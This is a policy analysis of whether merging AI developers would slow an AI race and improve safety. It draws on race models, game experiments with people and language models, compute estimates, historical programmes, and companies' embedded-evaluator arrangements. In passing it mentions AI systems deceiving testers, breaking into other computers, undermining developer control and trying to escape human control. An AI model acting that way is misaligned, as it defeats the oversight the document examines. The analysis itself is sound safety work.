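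The model's most important assumption for the debate about mergers is that each company's compute stays the same as *N* changes. When the model goes from three companies to two, the third company's chips disappear, whereas in a real merger the new company would keep them and could use them to go faster. The 53 per cent is therefore the risk after one competitor closes down, and doesn't account for pooled compute.

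Gan also assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of companies. In an alternative version, each company adds a fixed amount of hazard. The right-hand side of the racing condition is then 7.5 per cent for two companies, 8.3 for three and 7.5 for five, so five companies would race no harder than two. But there would be more companies that could cause a catastrophe, and the total risk still rises with each one added, up to the five that Gan tested.

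### When the industry's resources stay the same

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, come closer to a real merger because they hold total resources fixed and vary the number of firms sharing them. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When more firms split the same resources, they devote more to speed and less to safety, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous.

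This supports merging better than Gan's result does, because the merged firm keeps all the chips and other resources its parts had and uses more of them for safety. Whether the merged firm could also do more research with the same chips is a separate question about how research scales.

Polborn, who co-wrote this paper, had earlier built a model in which two competitors produced a worse outcome than five. Competitors in that model could restrict their systems without directly using up resources, and they were more cautious when there were more of them because a small advantage was less likely to win. In the later paper, safety uses up resources that a firm could have spent on finishing first.

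Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms below which a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Above that number, firms keep racing even though they expect to lose by succeeding, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them just as much. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

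The number of firms also determines whether more resources are dangerous. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but in a market with few firms it may also make AGI safer, because the firms can do more safety work as well as more research. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. On this view, a government that restricted chips after a merger might be making a mistake.

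Adding a competitor can sometimes make the others more cautious. According to the University of Chicago, a government-sponsored project designed to put safety first could have this effect on private firms. A project's purpose can therefore matter more than the number of projects. The commission that proposed an American Manhattan Project for AI wanted it to win the race, whereas this result requires a project that puts safety first.

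*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a firm may release a risky product too early to get ahead of its rivals, but may also hold back to learn from their trials. Premature release is more likely when the firms' technology is similar, as it is among American frontier developers. A merged developer would have no domestic rival to rush against, but it also couldn't learn from a domestic rival's mistakes before releasing its own model.

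In most of these models, competitors decide once and never react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that observe and respond to each other. They find that the firms can restrain themselves without a merger or a rule if the danger is high enough.

### Experiments with people and language models

The models assume that competitors calculate well and care only about the stated payoffs. Fernández Domingos and Han reported how people behave in a simple race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). Players in pairs repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. They chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind, and less often when they were ahead. These patterns came from exploratory analysis,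 not from the comparison the experiment was set up to make.

If governments react in the same way, a merger that widened America's lead might make the American project more cautious and the Chinese one more reckless.

In August, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026) extended the game to up to five players and had language models play it. In each round, a company moves forward by 1 if it plays Safe and by 1.5 if it plays Unsafe. Unsafe also earns more money in the round, whatever the others do. The race lasts at least five rounds, then has a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. The company in front wins 100 points, or shares them if tied, but a setback may then wipe out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is the fraction of rounds in which the company played Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the version of the game.

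The two-player part compared seven language models with 340 people from the earlier experiment. Over the first five rounds, the people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent. The people also differed much more from one another than copies of the same model did. This matters if the most reckless competitor determines the level of danger, because a simulation that uses the same model for every player will rarely include an unusually reckless player.

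Pham and colleagues ran 180 race games with three to five players, all of them OpenAI models. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed between models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last, much as people do. But when the prompt described the company's executive as someone who liked taking risks, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 per cent of the time in any position.

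This is weak evidence against the idea that fewer competitors race less. The experiment had no human players in its larger groups, and the money available in each round did not grow with the group. When everyone plays Safe, each company earns 1 point a round in a two-player race but loses 0.2 in a five-player one, so a change in behaviour could come from lower earnings as well as from more rivals. The setback also hits only the company that took the risks, so the experiment leaves out the hazard externality, one of the main reasons to expect separate developers to be careless.

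The language models may not have understood the game well either. Pham and colleagues separately tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, on the rules and the state of play. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time.

### What would make a merger safer

A merger is most likely to reduce racing if the remaining competitors want to win about as much as before. The formulas give a rough limit on how much that desire can grow before the benefit disappears. In the first model, going from five teams to two reduces the danger as long as enmity rises to less than two and a half times its old level. In Gan's, going from three companies to two helps as long as the contest becomes less than about 1.7 times as decisive as before. Neither margin is very large if the competitors change from companies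 that want customers into states that fear for their survival.

The effect of having fewer competitors also depends on whether the losers can do harm. If only the winner's system is dangerous, or if safety work competes with research for the same resources, fewer competitors tend to be safer. If any developer can cause a catastrophe and safety work takes few resources, having two rivals may be worse than having several. Real developers fit parts of both descriptions, because their weaker models can cause harm but their safety work takes chips and researchers that they could use to get ahead.

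A merger inside one bloc is most likely to slow the race if the other bloc stays as hostile as before and the merged project gains no speed from combining resources. Fewer competitors would then probably race less, but a common rule that all the companies obeyed would also remove the rivalry between them, without a merger.

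## How much pooling would speed up research

Merging companies can let one research programme use more chips, but it doesn't increase the total number of chips. If five companies own five million chips between them, their merged project starts with the same five million and gets more only as fast as somebody pays for them.

Pooling therefore speeds up research once, after which the project's compute grows no faster than the bloc's did before. The speedup comes partly from the larger runs and fewer duplicated experiments that critics of merging expect. The project can also combine methods that the companies had kept secret. If one company has found a more efficient way to train and another has better data, the merged project has both on its first day, without extra chips.

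The companies couldn't use all their chips for research, because some would still be running models for customers. Some chips also work poorly together. Google trains on processors of its own design and many others use Nvidia's, so engineers would have to adapt their software before a team could switch from one to the other. Data centres hundreds of miles apart are hard to use for one training run but can easily run separate experiments, so pooling would probably help with experiments first.

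### A calculation with three companies

Gan's model of the race includes a formula for the length of the takeoff period, which ends when AI surpasses human scientists. The figures below come from applying that formula to three companies' chips as if one project owned them, a calculation Gan does not make.

At any given level of capability, the pace of research is proportional to (*xK*)<sup>ε</sup>. Here *K* is the developer's compute, *x* is its research share, and ε is the research elasticity, which measures how much faster research goes when it has more compute. Gan sets ε at one half, so quadrupling the research compute doubles the pace. Compute doubles every six months, and a company that spends half of it on research takes 18 months. If a merged project has *M* times as much research compute as one company had, the number of months it takes, *T*, follows from

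2<sup>ε*T*/6</sup> = 1 + (2<sup>3ε</sup> − 1)/*M*<sup>ε</sup>.

For three equal companies that keep their research share at 50 per cent, *M* is 3. The right-hand side is then 1 + 1.83/1.73, or about 2.06, and *T* is about 12.5 months. Pooling saves five and a half months out of 18.

The project could instead cut its research share to about 17 per cent. It would then have as much research compute as one company had before, and would take the same 18 months. That would free a third of the pooled chips, as many as one of the companies used to own, for safety research or for customers.

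The saving depends heavily on the elasticity:

| Research elasticity | Pace at a given capability | Length of the period | Loss of efficiency that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times as fast | 14.5 months | 24% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 times as fast | 12.5 months | 42% |
| 1 | 3 times as fast | 10.4 months | 67% |

An elasticity of one means that three times the chips produce three times the progress. The true figure is probably lower, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and researchers try their most promising ideas first and use extra chips on weaker ones. Even with an elasticity of one, tripling the chips shortens the period by less than two-thirds, because a slower company owns more chips by the time it reaches the later stages and so makes up some of the lost time.

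Nobody has measured the elasticity well. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. The exponent on compute is close to Gan's and would make the period last 12.8 months. But a merger pools the three companies' researchers as well as their chips. If both inputs tripled and every extra researcher were as useful as the first, the pace would triple and the period would last about eight months. Tripling is the upper limit, since researchers at rival companies have many of the same ideas.

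The calculation also overstates the benefit of merging because it assumes that separate companies learn nothing from one another. In practice they read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so they already have some of the benefit. It also assumes that the companies have equal compute, which they don't. If the leader owned half of the chips and the other two a quarter each, merging would only double the leader's compute, and its 18 months would become 14.4.

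Temporary disruption from the merger would delay research less than lasting inefficiency would. In the formula, the merged project could stop research completely for almost ten months and still finish in 18 months, because the companies do most of their useful work late in the period, when chips are plentiful and AI systems help more.

### Epoch's national project and the spending of 2026

Berg and Ho, writing for the research group Epoch AI in July 2025, estimated that an American national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations by the end of 2027. Such a run would be about 500 times as large as the biggest one when they wrote and 10,000 times as large as the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.

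Berg and Ho reached this figure in two ways. First, they assumed an Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 per cent spent on hardware and chips giving 30 per cent more computing per dollar each year. A 100-day training run would then come to 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations. Second, they extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) and a run of 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. They thought new gas plants could supply it if the government gave the plants priority.

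Berg and Ho estimated that consolidation would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. Training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so that increase equals 12 to 14 months of ordinary growth. The whole project would bring the growth of training runs forward by about two years, including the year or so from pooling. Under Gan's formula, the four- to fivefold increase would shorten the 18-month period to between 10.3 and 11.2 months.

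Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put American technology companies' spending in 2026 at $670 billion, about nine-tenths of what Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized programme would have spent in three years. 鲍 reports in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注* that Google alone is spending about $200 billion, which is most of the programme's annual budget.

Berg and Ho's first method can also convert the $670 billion into compute. If prices fell as they expected, the chips bought in one year could carry out a 100-day run of about 1 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, half the size of the one they imagined for the end of 2027. No company could do this, because the chips belong to several owners and many are used to serve customers. A merger in late 2026 would therefore mainly add the jump in compute that comes from pooling.

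Berg and Ho doubted that a project could use so much compute at once. Before a very large run, engineers make smaller trial runs to find out what goes wrong at each size, and they have to do these in order however many chips they have. Berg and Ho suggested that this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected.

### What the developers credit for their progress

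Pooling compute should speed research up if extra compute has been driving recent gains, but a merger could hurt gains that came from good management. In October 2026, Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to both more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, although AI had automated some parts of it.

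A month later, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different emphasis, telling the Financial Times that AI systems helping to improve their successors had been a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four of the models between 13 October and 18 November.

The evidence from Anthropic is just as hard to interpret. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week investigation by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up,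 and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of it to AI assistance.

Tadepalli replies that training compute is the wrong measure, because researchers with AI assistants have more ideas to test and a sensible company gives them more chips for experiments. Once he allows for that, AI assistance explains less than half of the acceleration. If he is right, experiments are short of chips and pooling would help a good deal. If METR is right, a merger would help the weaker companies most, by giving their staff the best internal model. The leading company already has that model, so the frontier would gain less.

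### How a merged project could waste its advantage

Research speed depends on thousands of small decisions, such as which experiment to run first, whom to promote and how to find the fault in a failing training run. When several companies compete, the best-run one determines how fast the frontier advances. A merged project has one management, which may not be the best of them. Suppose the best of three equal-sized companies gets 1.5 times as much from its chips as a typical one. If the merged project is only as good as the typical company, it goes 1.73/1.5, or about 1.15, times as fast as the best company did. Most of the gain from pooling is then lost without anyone making a serious mistake.

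A single project may also bet on the wrong idea. DeepMind used to work in teams of two or three people, and a former employee quoted in the Substack essay *Google* recalled that putting 50 people on one project was "unheard of" before large language models. Meanwhile, OpenAI was building ever larger systems. If DeepMind had been the bloc's only developer in 2019, large language models might have arrived years later. A merged project could protect itself by funding several teams with different plans, but the teams would compete for the same chips, and the project's leaders would be tempted to close the one that looked weakest.

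Staff may leave too. People who joined a small laboratory to choose their own research problems may not want to work for a large one that assigns them. This is more serious in a partial merger than in a complete one, because unhappy researchers can take what they know to a rival in the same bloc. After a complete merger, the bloc has only one frontier developer, so they would have to give up frontier work or move abroad.

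### What mergers did to innovation in other industries

The hard-disk industry had five manufacturers until three deals in 2011 and 2012 left it with three. Bennato, Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Mergers and Innovation*, followed the survivors from 2007 to 2016. The table gives the change in each firm's average after the mergers, in standard deviations:

| | Seagate | Western Digital | Toshiba |
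|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending relative to revenue | +0.20 | +0.42 | +0.13 |
| Patent activity | +0.15 | −0.16 | −0.75 |
| New models | +0.54 | −0.70 | +0.40 |
| Price per gigabyte | −1.35 | −0.53 | −1.35 |

The mergers can't have caused all of these changes. Western Digital's research spending began to climb more than a year before it announced its deal. Toshiba's spending jumped in 2009, possibly because it had bought Fujitsu's disk business, and then stayed fairly level. Prices would probably have fallen without the mergers.

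To separate the mergers' effects from such trends, Bennato and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change at each merged firm with the change over the same years at firms that made solid-state drives and flash memory. Seagate's research became more productive after its merger. In the versions of the test where the two groups had followed similar trends before the merger, each extra standard deviation of research spending cut Seagate's price per gigabyte by 1.6 to 2.4 standard deviations more than it had before the merger. Western Digital's results were mixed.

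The comparison has weaknesses. Solid-state drives partly compete with hard disks, so the mergers may have affected the comparison firms too. China's competition authority also restricted the merged firms' research, although they could use each other's patents immediately. Bennato, Davies and colleagues (2021) later evaluated the mergers together with such interventions. An AI merger might come with similar conditions, which would delay the gains from pooling.

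Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, studied a longer period in the same industry, during which about a dozen firms became three. They built a model in which firms decide whether to invest, merge or leave, and fitted it to the industry's data. They found that an extra competitor increases innovation a good deal when there are few firms, but little once there are several. If AI followed the same pattern, going from five developers to four would reduce innovation only a little, while going from two to one could reduce it much more.

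Igami and Uetake changed their advice on when to block mergers as they revised their study. In a 2016 draft, they concluded that the authorities should block mergers once five or fewer firms remained. Bennato and colleagues cite a 2017 version that put the number at six. In his summary of a later version, Igami concludes that the usual practice of blocking mergers at three or fewer firms is about right. These answers ranged from three to six for a single industry with 20 years of data, so nobody should expect to calculate the best number of AI developers.

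The evidence from drug companies is more discouraging. Bennato and colleagues cite three studies of pharmaceutical mergers, published between 2007 and 2016, that all found significant falls in innovation. Part of the reason may not apply to AI. A drug company that buys a rival may cancel the rival's new medicine to protect sales of its own, whereas a state project trying to build the most capable model has no old product to protect. But drug research also involves many uncertain projects, and a merged company may keep fewer of them. Bennato and colleagues cite theoretical work by Letina in which mergers reduce both the duplication of research and the variety of projects.

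In all these studies, innovation could change because the merged firm had better resources or because it had less reason to innovate, so they can't show how much pooling would do by itself. The studies also define an increase in innovation differently. In a study of mobile phone operators that Bennato and colleagues mention, each operator in a concentrated market invested more, but there was no sign that the industry as a whole did. The speed of frontier AI depends more on the leading project than on the total amount of research, so a merger could advance the frontier even if the bloc did less research overall.

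### Google Brain and DeepMind

The closest case in AI is Google's merger of its two laboratories, DeepMind and Brain, in April 2023. Before the merger, they duplicated work and competed for compute, according to *Google DeepMind After the Merger* (2026). DeepMind put research first, while Brain focused more on getting its work into products. Google merged them because ChatGPT had embarrassed it. Google had the researchers, the chips and the basic technology, but not a competitive product.

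Google's merged laboratory took about two and a half years to reach the front of the field. Gemini 3 Pro was arguably the world's best model in November 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking*, and prompted Sam Altman to declare a "code red" at OpenAI. By July 2026, SemiAnalysis thought Google had fallen dramatically behind its two main rivals. Google released Gemini 4 that October.

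Having one laboratory did not end Google's arguments over chips. SemiAnalysis describes a desperate fight for compute between Gemini's developers and Google's cloud business, which rents computing to outside customers, and says the cloud business won. A government could order a national project to put research first, but that would mean giving up revenue from outside customers or making them wait.

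Because of the merger, Google also lost some variety in its research and some of its best-known people. Turing Post, citing the Financial Times, reports that the team behind AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has broken up. Google moved most of the original members to Gemini projects, and nearly a quarter left the company. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, moved to a coding team and then left for Anthropic with two colleagues. Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, joined OpenAI. Google also changed the laboratory's leadership in 2026, giving Demis Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu new roles, as Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

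None of this shows whether Google would have done better with two laboratories, and some of these people might have left anyway. But the two laboratories already had the same owner and chief executive and used the same chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have much less in common, so merging them would probably take longer.

### British and American bomb work

In 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States in atomic bomb research. A British committee code-named MAUD had concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and its report helped persuade the Americans to make a serious effort. That autumn the Americans suggested working together, but the British hesitated. A year later the Americans had far more money, factories and staff, and they soon cut off most of the information they had been sharing. The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 joined the two efforts again.

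Britain then sent some of its best physicists to America, including about two dozen to the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. One of them, James Tuck, suggested shaping the explosives like lenses to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly. Others worked on the theory of that design or on enriching uranium. They were a tiny fraction of the more than 100,000 people employed on the project, and General Leslie Groves, who ran it, later judged their contribution "helpful but not vital". Pooling sped up the British far more than the Americans, though Britain did not test a bomb of its own until 1952.

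The case suggests that a merger adds less speed when one partner is much larger, but that a few people with the right knowledge can contribute more than their share of the staff. It also shows how a single project can pursue several approaches at once. The Americans built plants for different methods of enriching uranium and reactors for making plutonium, without knowing which would work. In July 1944 they found that their original plutonium bomb design would go off too early, so they switched to the design with explosive lenses, which a small group had started studying the year before. A project with less money might have closed that group.

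### The Soviet Moon programme

The Soviet Union is the usual example of what happens without pooling. Its space programme had no equivalent of NASA. Powerful engineers ran design bureaus that competed for the leadership's support. In August 1964, three years after President Kennedy had committed the United States to a Moon landing, the Soviet government assigned its own landing to Sergei Korolev's bureau and a separate flight around the Moon to Vladimir Chelomei's. Each bureau had its own rocket and spacecraft.

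Korolev had also fallen out with the country's leading engine designer, Valentin Glushko, over which fuel to use. He turned instead to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau made aircraft engines and had little experience with rockets. The resulting rocket, the N1, had 30 engines in its first stage, and the engineers never fired the complete stage on the ground before launching it. All four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed.

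Rivalry wasn't the only reason the Soviet Moon programme failed. The programme also started late, had much less money than Apollo, and lost Korolev, who died in January 1966. The same system of competing bureaus had put the first satellite and the first person into orbit, but it failed when the goal required one enormous machine and the bureaus had to split a budget barely big enough for one bureau.

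American AI companies are in a better position than the Soviet bureaus were. Each can raise its own money and already trains frontier models. Splitting the work would hurt them as much as it hurt the bureaus only if the next step in AI needed a training run that none of them could afford alone.

### When pooling would speed research up

A crash programme works best when people already know what to build. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, argue that AGI research may reach a point where theory gives a clear route, and that a Manhattan Project-like effort could then greatly shorten the remaining time. Putting everybody on one plan before that point is riskier. The Americans produced a controlled nuclear chain reaction in December 1942, so the basic physics was no longer in doubt by the time of the Quebec Agreement.

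AI developers disagree about how close they are to AI that can improve itself. 鲍 reports that at a conference in August 2026, researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI said it might arrive in 2027 or 2028. DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, also expected it within a few years, but admitted that present technology was far from redesigning itself. Pooling should help a great deal if the remaining work is mostly larger runs and more experiments, but if it depends on a new idea, several independent laboratories may find it sooner than a merged one.

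For three equal companies, the earlier calculation gives a rough test of whether the merged project would be faster. Let *m* be its efficiency compared with theirs and *x* its research share. Its pace at a given capability, compared with one company's, is

*m* × (3*x*/0.5)<sup>ε</sup>.

If a merged project keeps using half of its compute for research and the elasticity is one half, it is faster than the companies it replaced unless its efficiency falls by more than 42 per cent. A loss that large is possible, but neither the hard-disk mergers nor Google's gives clear evidence of one, so a project that kept that research share would probably be faster.

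A smaller research share could change that. If the project lost a fifth of its efficiency and cut its research share to 25 per cent, research would move at 0.8 × √1.5, or about 0.98, times the old pace. To go much slower, its leaders would have to devote an even smaller share of their chips to research.

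## Whether a single project would use its freedom for safety

A merged project could be cautious without losing customers to another company in its bloc. Its leaders would still have to choose caution over other uses of the time and chips. Pressure to hurry could come from the project's own teams, the deadlines its leaders set, and the government that paid for it.

Suppose the project has two teams building the next model in different ways, and after a year the director will give most of the chips to the team with the better model. A team that spends three months investigating a fault may lose its chips to the other, much as a company may lose customers to a rival. Researchers also want the approach they have worked on for years to win. Google's model developers and its cloud business compete for chips even though they have the same owner.

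A project's director can change what its teams compete for, a power the head of a company doesn't have over the market. The director could guarantee each team's chips for two years, or reward the team that finds the most serious faults. Rivalry inside a project is therefore easier to control than rivalry between companies, as long as the director wants to control it.

Deadlines are hard for a large project to avoid because it has to plan chip deliveries, power supplies and the work of hundreds of researchers around common dates. Once its leaders have promised a date to a president, missing it is embarrassing, and staff learn to tell their managers what they want to hear. Final safety tests suffer most because they come last, after earlier stages have run late.

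The government can also decide that the project is too slow and set up another team to compete with it. The United States did this with its nuclear weapons programme.

### Livermore, a rival inside one programme

Until 1952 the United States designed all its nuclear weapons at Los Alamos. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and five months later President Truman told the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the programme, to continue work on a hydrogen bomb. The physicist Edward Teller had wanted to build one since the war. He thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly, and he fell out with its director, Norris Bradbury, who chose somebody else to lead the work. Teller left in 1951 and campaigned for a second laboratory.

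The commission's scientific advisers, under Robert Oppenheimer, opposed the idea because it would divide a small number of experts. But Teller had the support of Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, and of the Air Force, which considered setting up a laboratory of its own. The commission gave way, and in September 1952 the new laboratory opened at Livermore, California, under Herbert York, a 30-year-old physicist.

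Los Alamos exploded the first full-scale hydrogen device two months later, so it had not needed a rival to build one. Livermore stayed open anyway. Its staff looked for bolder designs than Los Alamos's, and their first two tests, in the spring of 1953, were embarrassing failures. One explosion was so weak that it left part of the bomb's steel tower standing.

In 1956 the Navy wanted a warhead light enough for a missile that submarines could carry. Teller promised one lighter than most experts thought possible in the time, while Los Alamos gave a more cautious estimate. Teller's laboratory, Livermore, got the work, and the first warheads went to sea in 1960. Its engineers could not rule out that an accident would set off a small nuclear explosion, so they had added a mechanical safety device. By 1966 that device had become so unreliable that perhaps three-quarters of the warheads of one version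 would not have worked.

The two laboratories also checked each other's work. This became more important after the United States stopped explosive tests in 1992, because experts at one laboratory could still examine the other's warheads and challenge its calculations.

Livermore is good evidence that rivalry can survive inside one government programme, but weaker evidence that the rivalry is dangerous. Its failed bombs produced small explosions at a test site, whereas an AI system that fails during development might break into other computers, as OpenAI's did. Bomb designers also needed the government's permission for every test, while an AI team can test a new model in its own data centre the same afternoon. The United States created Livermore to compete with a laboratory that had no rival. An AI project would begin with staff who had spent years trying to beat one another, so its internal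 rivalries might be stronger.

### NASA's deadlines and the loss of Challenger

In the 1980s NASA was the only American organisation that flew astronauts. It had won support for the space shuttle by promising cheap and frequent flights. It flew nine missions in 1985, planned 15 for 1986 and wanted to reach 24 a year by 1990. Spare parts were so scarce that technicians took them from one shuttle to prepare another.

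The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, with rubber rings to seal the joints. From 1981, engineers found that hot gas had damaged the rings on some flights. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, warned his managers in July 1985 that a failed joint could cost lives.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers told NASA not to launch Challenger if the booster joints were colder than 12°C, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked whether they expected him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, and one told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat". The company withdrew its objection. The senior NASA officials who approved the launch never heard about the argument. The air was about 2°C the next morning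 when a joint leaked, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the flight schedule had strained the whole programme, and that Thiokol had changed its mind to please a major customer. NASA had its own safety staff, but nobody invited them to that evening's discussion. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, reported that some managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

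The sociologist Diane Vaughan later disputed that managers had knowingly gambled to meet a deadline. In her account, they had gradually come to treat damaged rings as normal because each flight with ring damage had returned safely. If she is right, a project could make the same mistake without a deadline. An AI team might get used to models that sometimes deceive their testers because earlier deceptions had done no harm.

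The comparison with NASA is limited because the shuttle competed with Europe's Ariane rocket for commercial satellite launches, while a merged AI project might not have to compete for customers. Thiokol's engineers could also measure the burnt O-rings, while AI researchers often have to guess what a strange test result means.

NASA's response to the accident is more encouraging for supporters of merging. It stopped flying the shuttle for 32 months, even though no other American operator could fly its astronauts in the meantime. But it stopped only after seven people had died, and no foreign power was about to gain a decisive advantage in space. An AI project with a seven-month lead over China would find it much harder to stop for 32 months.

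### What rivals contribute to safety

Competitors have a reason to look for faults in each other's models that the developers would rather not find. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found that some of OpenAI's models were too willing to help with dangerous requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Colleagues in a merged project could run the same tests, but they would have less to gain from embarrassing one another, and their managers could keep the results private.

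Good practice can also spread between competitors. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published a similar framework in May 2024. But the British government had asked companies for safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written theirs even without Anthropic's example.

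Rivalry doesn't always prevent a company from slowing down. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing some reinforcement learning after the incidents of 2026.

### Did OpenAI copy Anthropic?

Anthropic soon began to keep Amodei's September promise to admit outside evaluators. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the first agreement on 18 September. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expected to spend at least $1 billion over five years building up this kind of evaluation. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work.

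Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks, and let them use internal tools much as its own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what qualifies.

METR soon published a partial disagreement with its host, Anthropic, which had assessed the risk that its models would speed up AI research dangerously. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company has little reason to volunteer such a finding about itself.

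On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would examine its work: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has a different task:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
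- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

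Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

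The limits also affect what the public will learn, because Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, and OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, treats Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's. That is likely, since Altman made his promise the same month and offered nearly the same thing. But Mowshowitz notes that when OpenAI announced the programme, it credited the White House accord, which both companies had signed, and did not mention the promise.

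The companies had also learned from the same accident, the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. This gave OpenAI a reason to let outsiders in sooner, whatever Anthropic did. OpenAI had already taken part in an outside assessment pilot with Anthropic, Google and Meta, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. In September, Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding such work.

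So Anthropic's promise probably influenced Altman's, but there is no good evidence that METR's arrival at Anthropic in October caused OpenAI's programme in November. The episode also shows that a promise is easier to copy than the access it describes. Companies competing for a good reputation benefit from the announcement straight away, and few people read the terms two months later.

Critics doubt that even Anthropic's version is enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has close social ties to the company and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Cotra thinks that talk of verifying and auditing is premature when researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

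A merger would remove the commercial reason for redacting evaluators' evidence, and the government could order full access from the first day. But national secrecy might replace commercial secrecy, and evaluators would have only one place to work. If Anthropic expelled METR, METR could still study frontier models at OpenAI and tell the public what had happened, whereas expulsion from a single national project would end its access to frontier models.

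### Seven safety features for a single project

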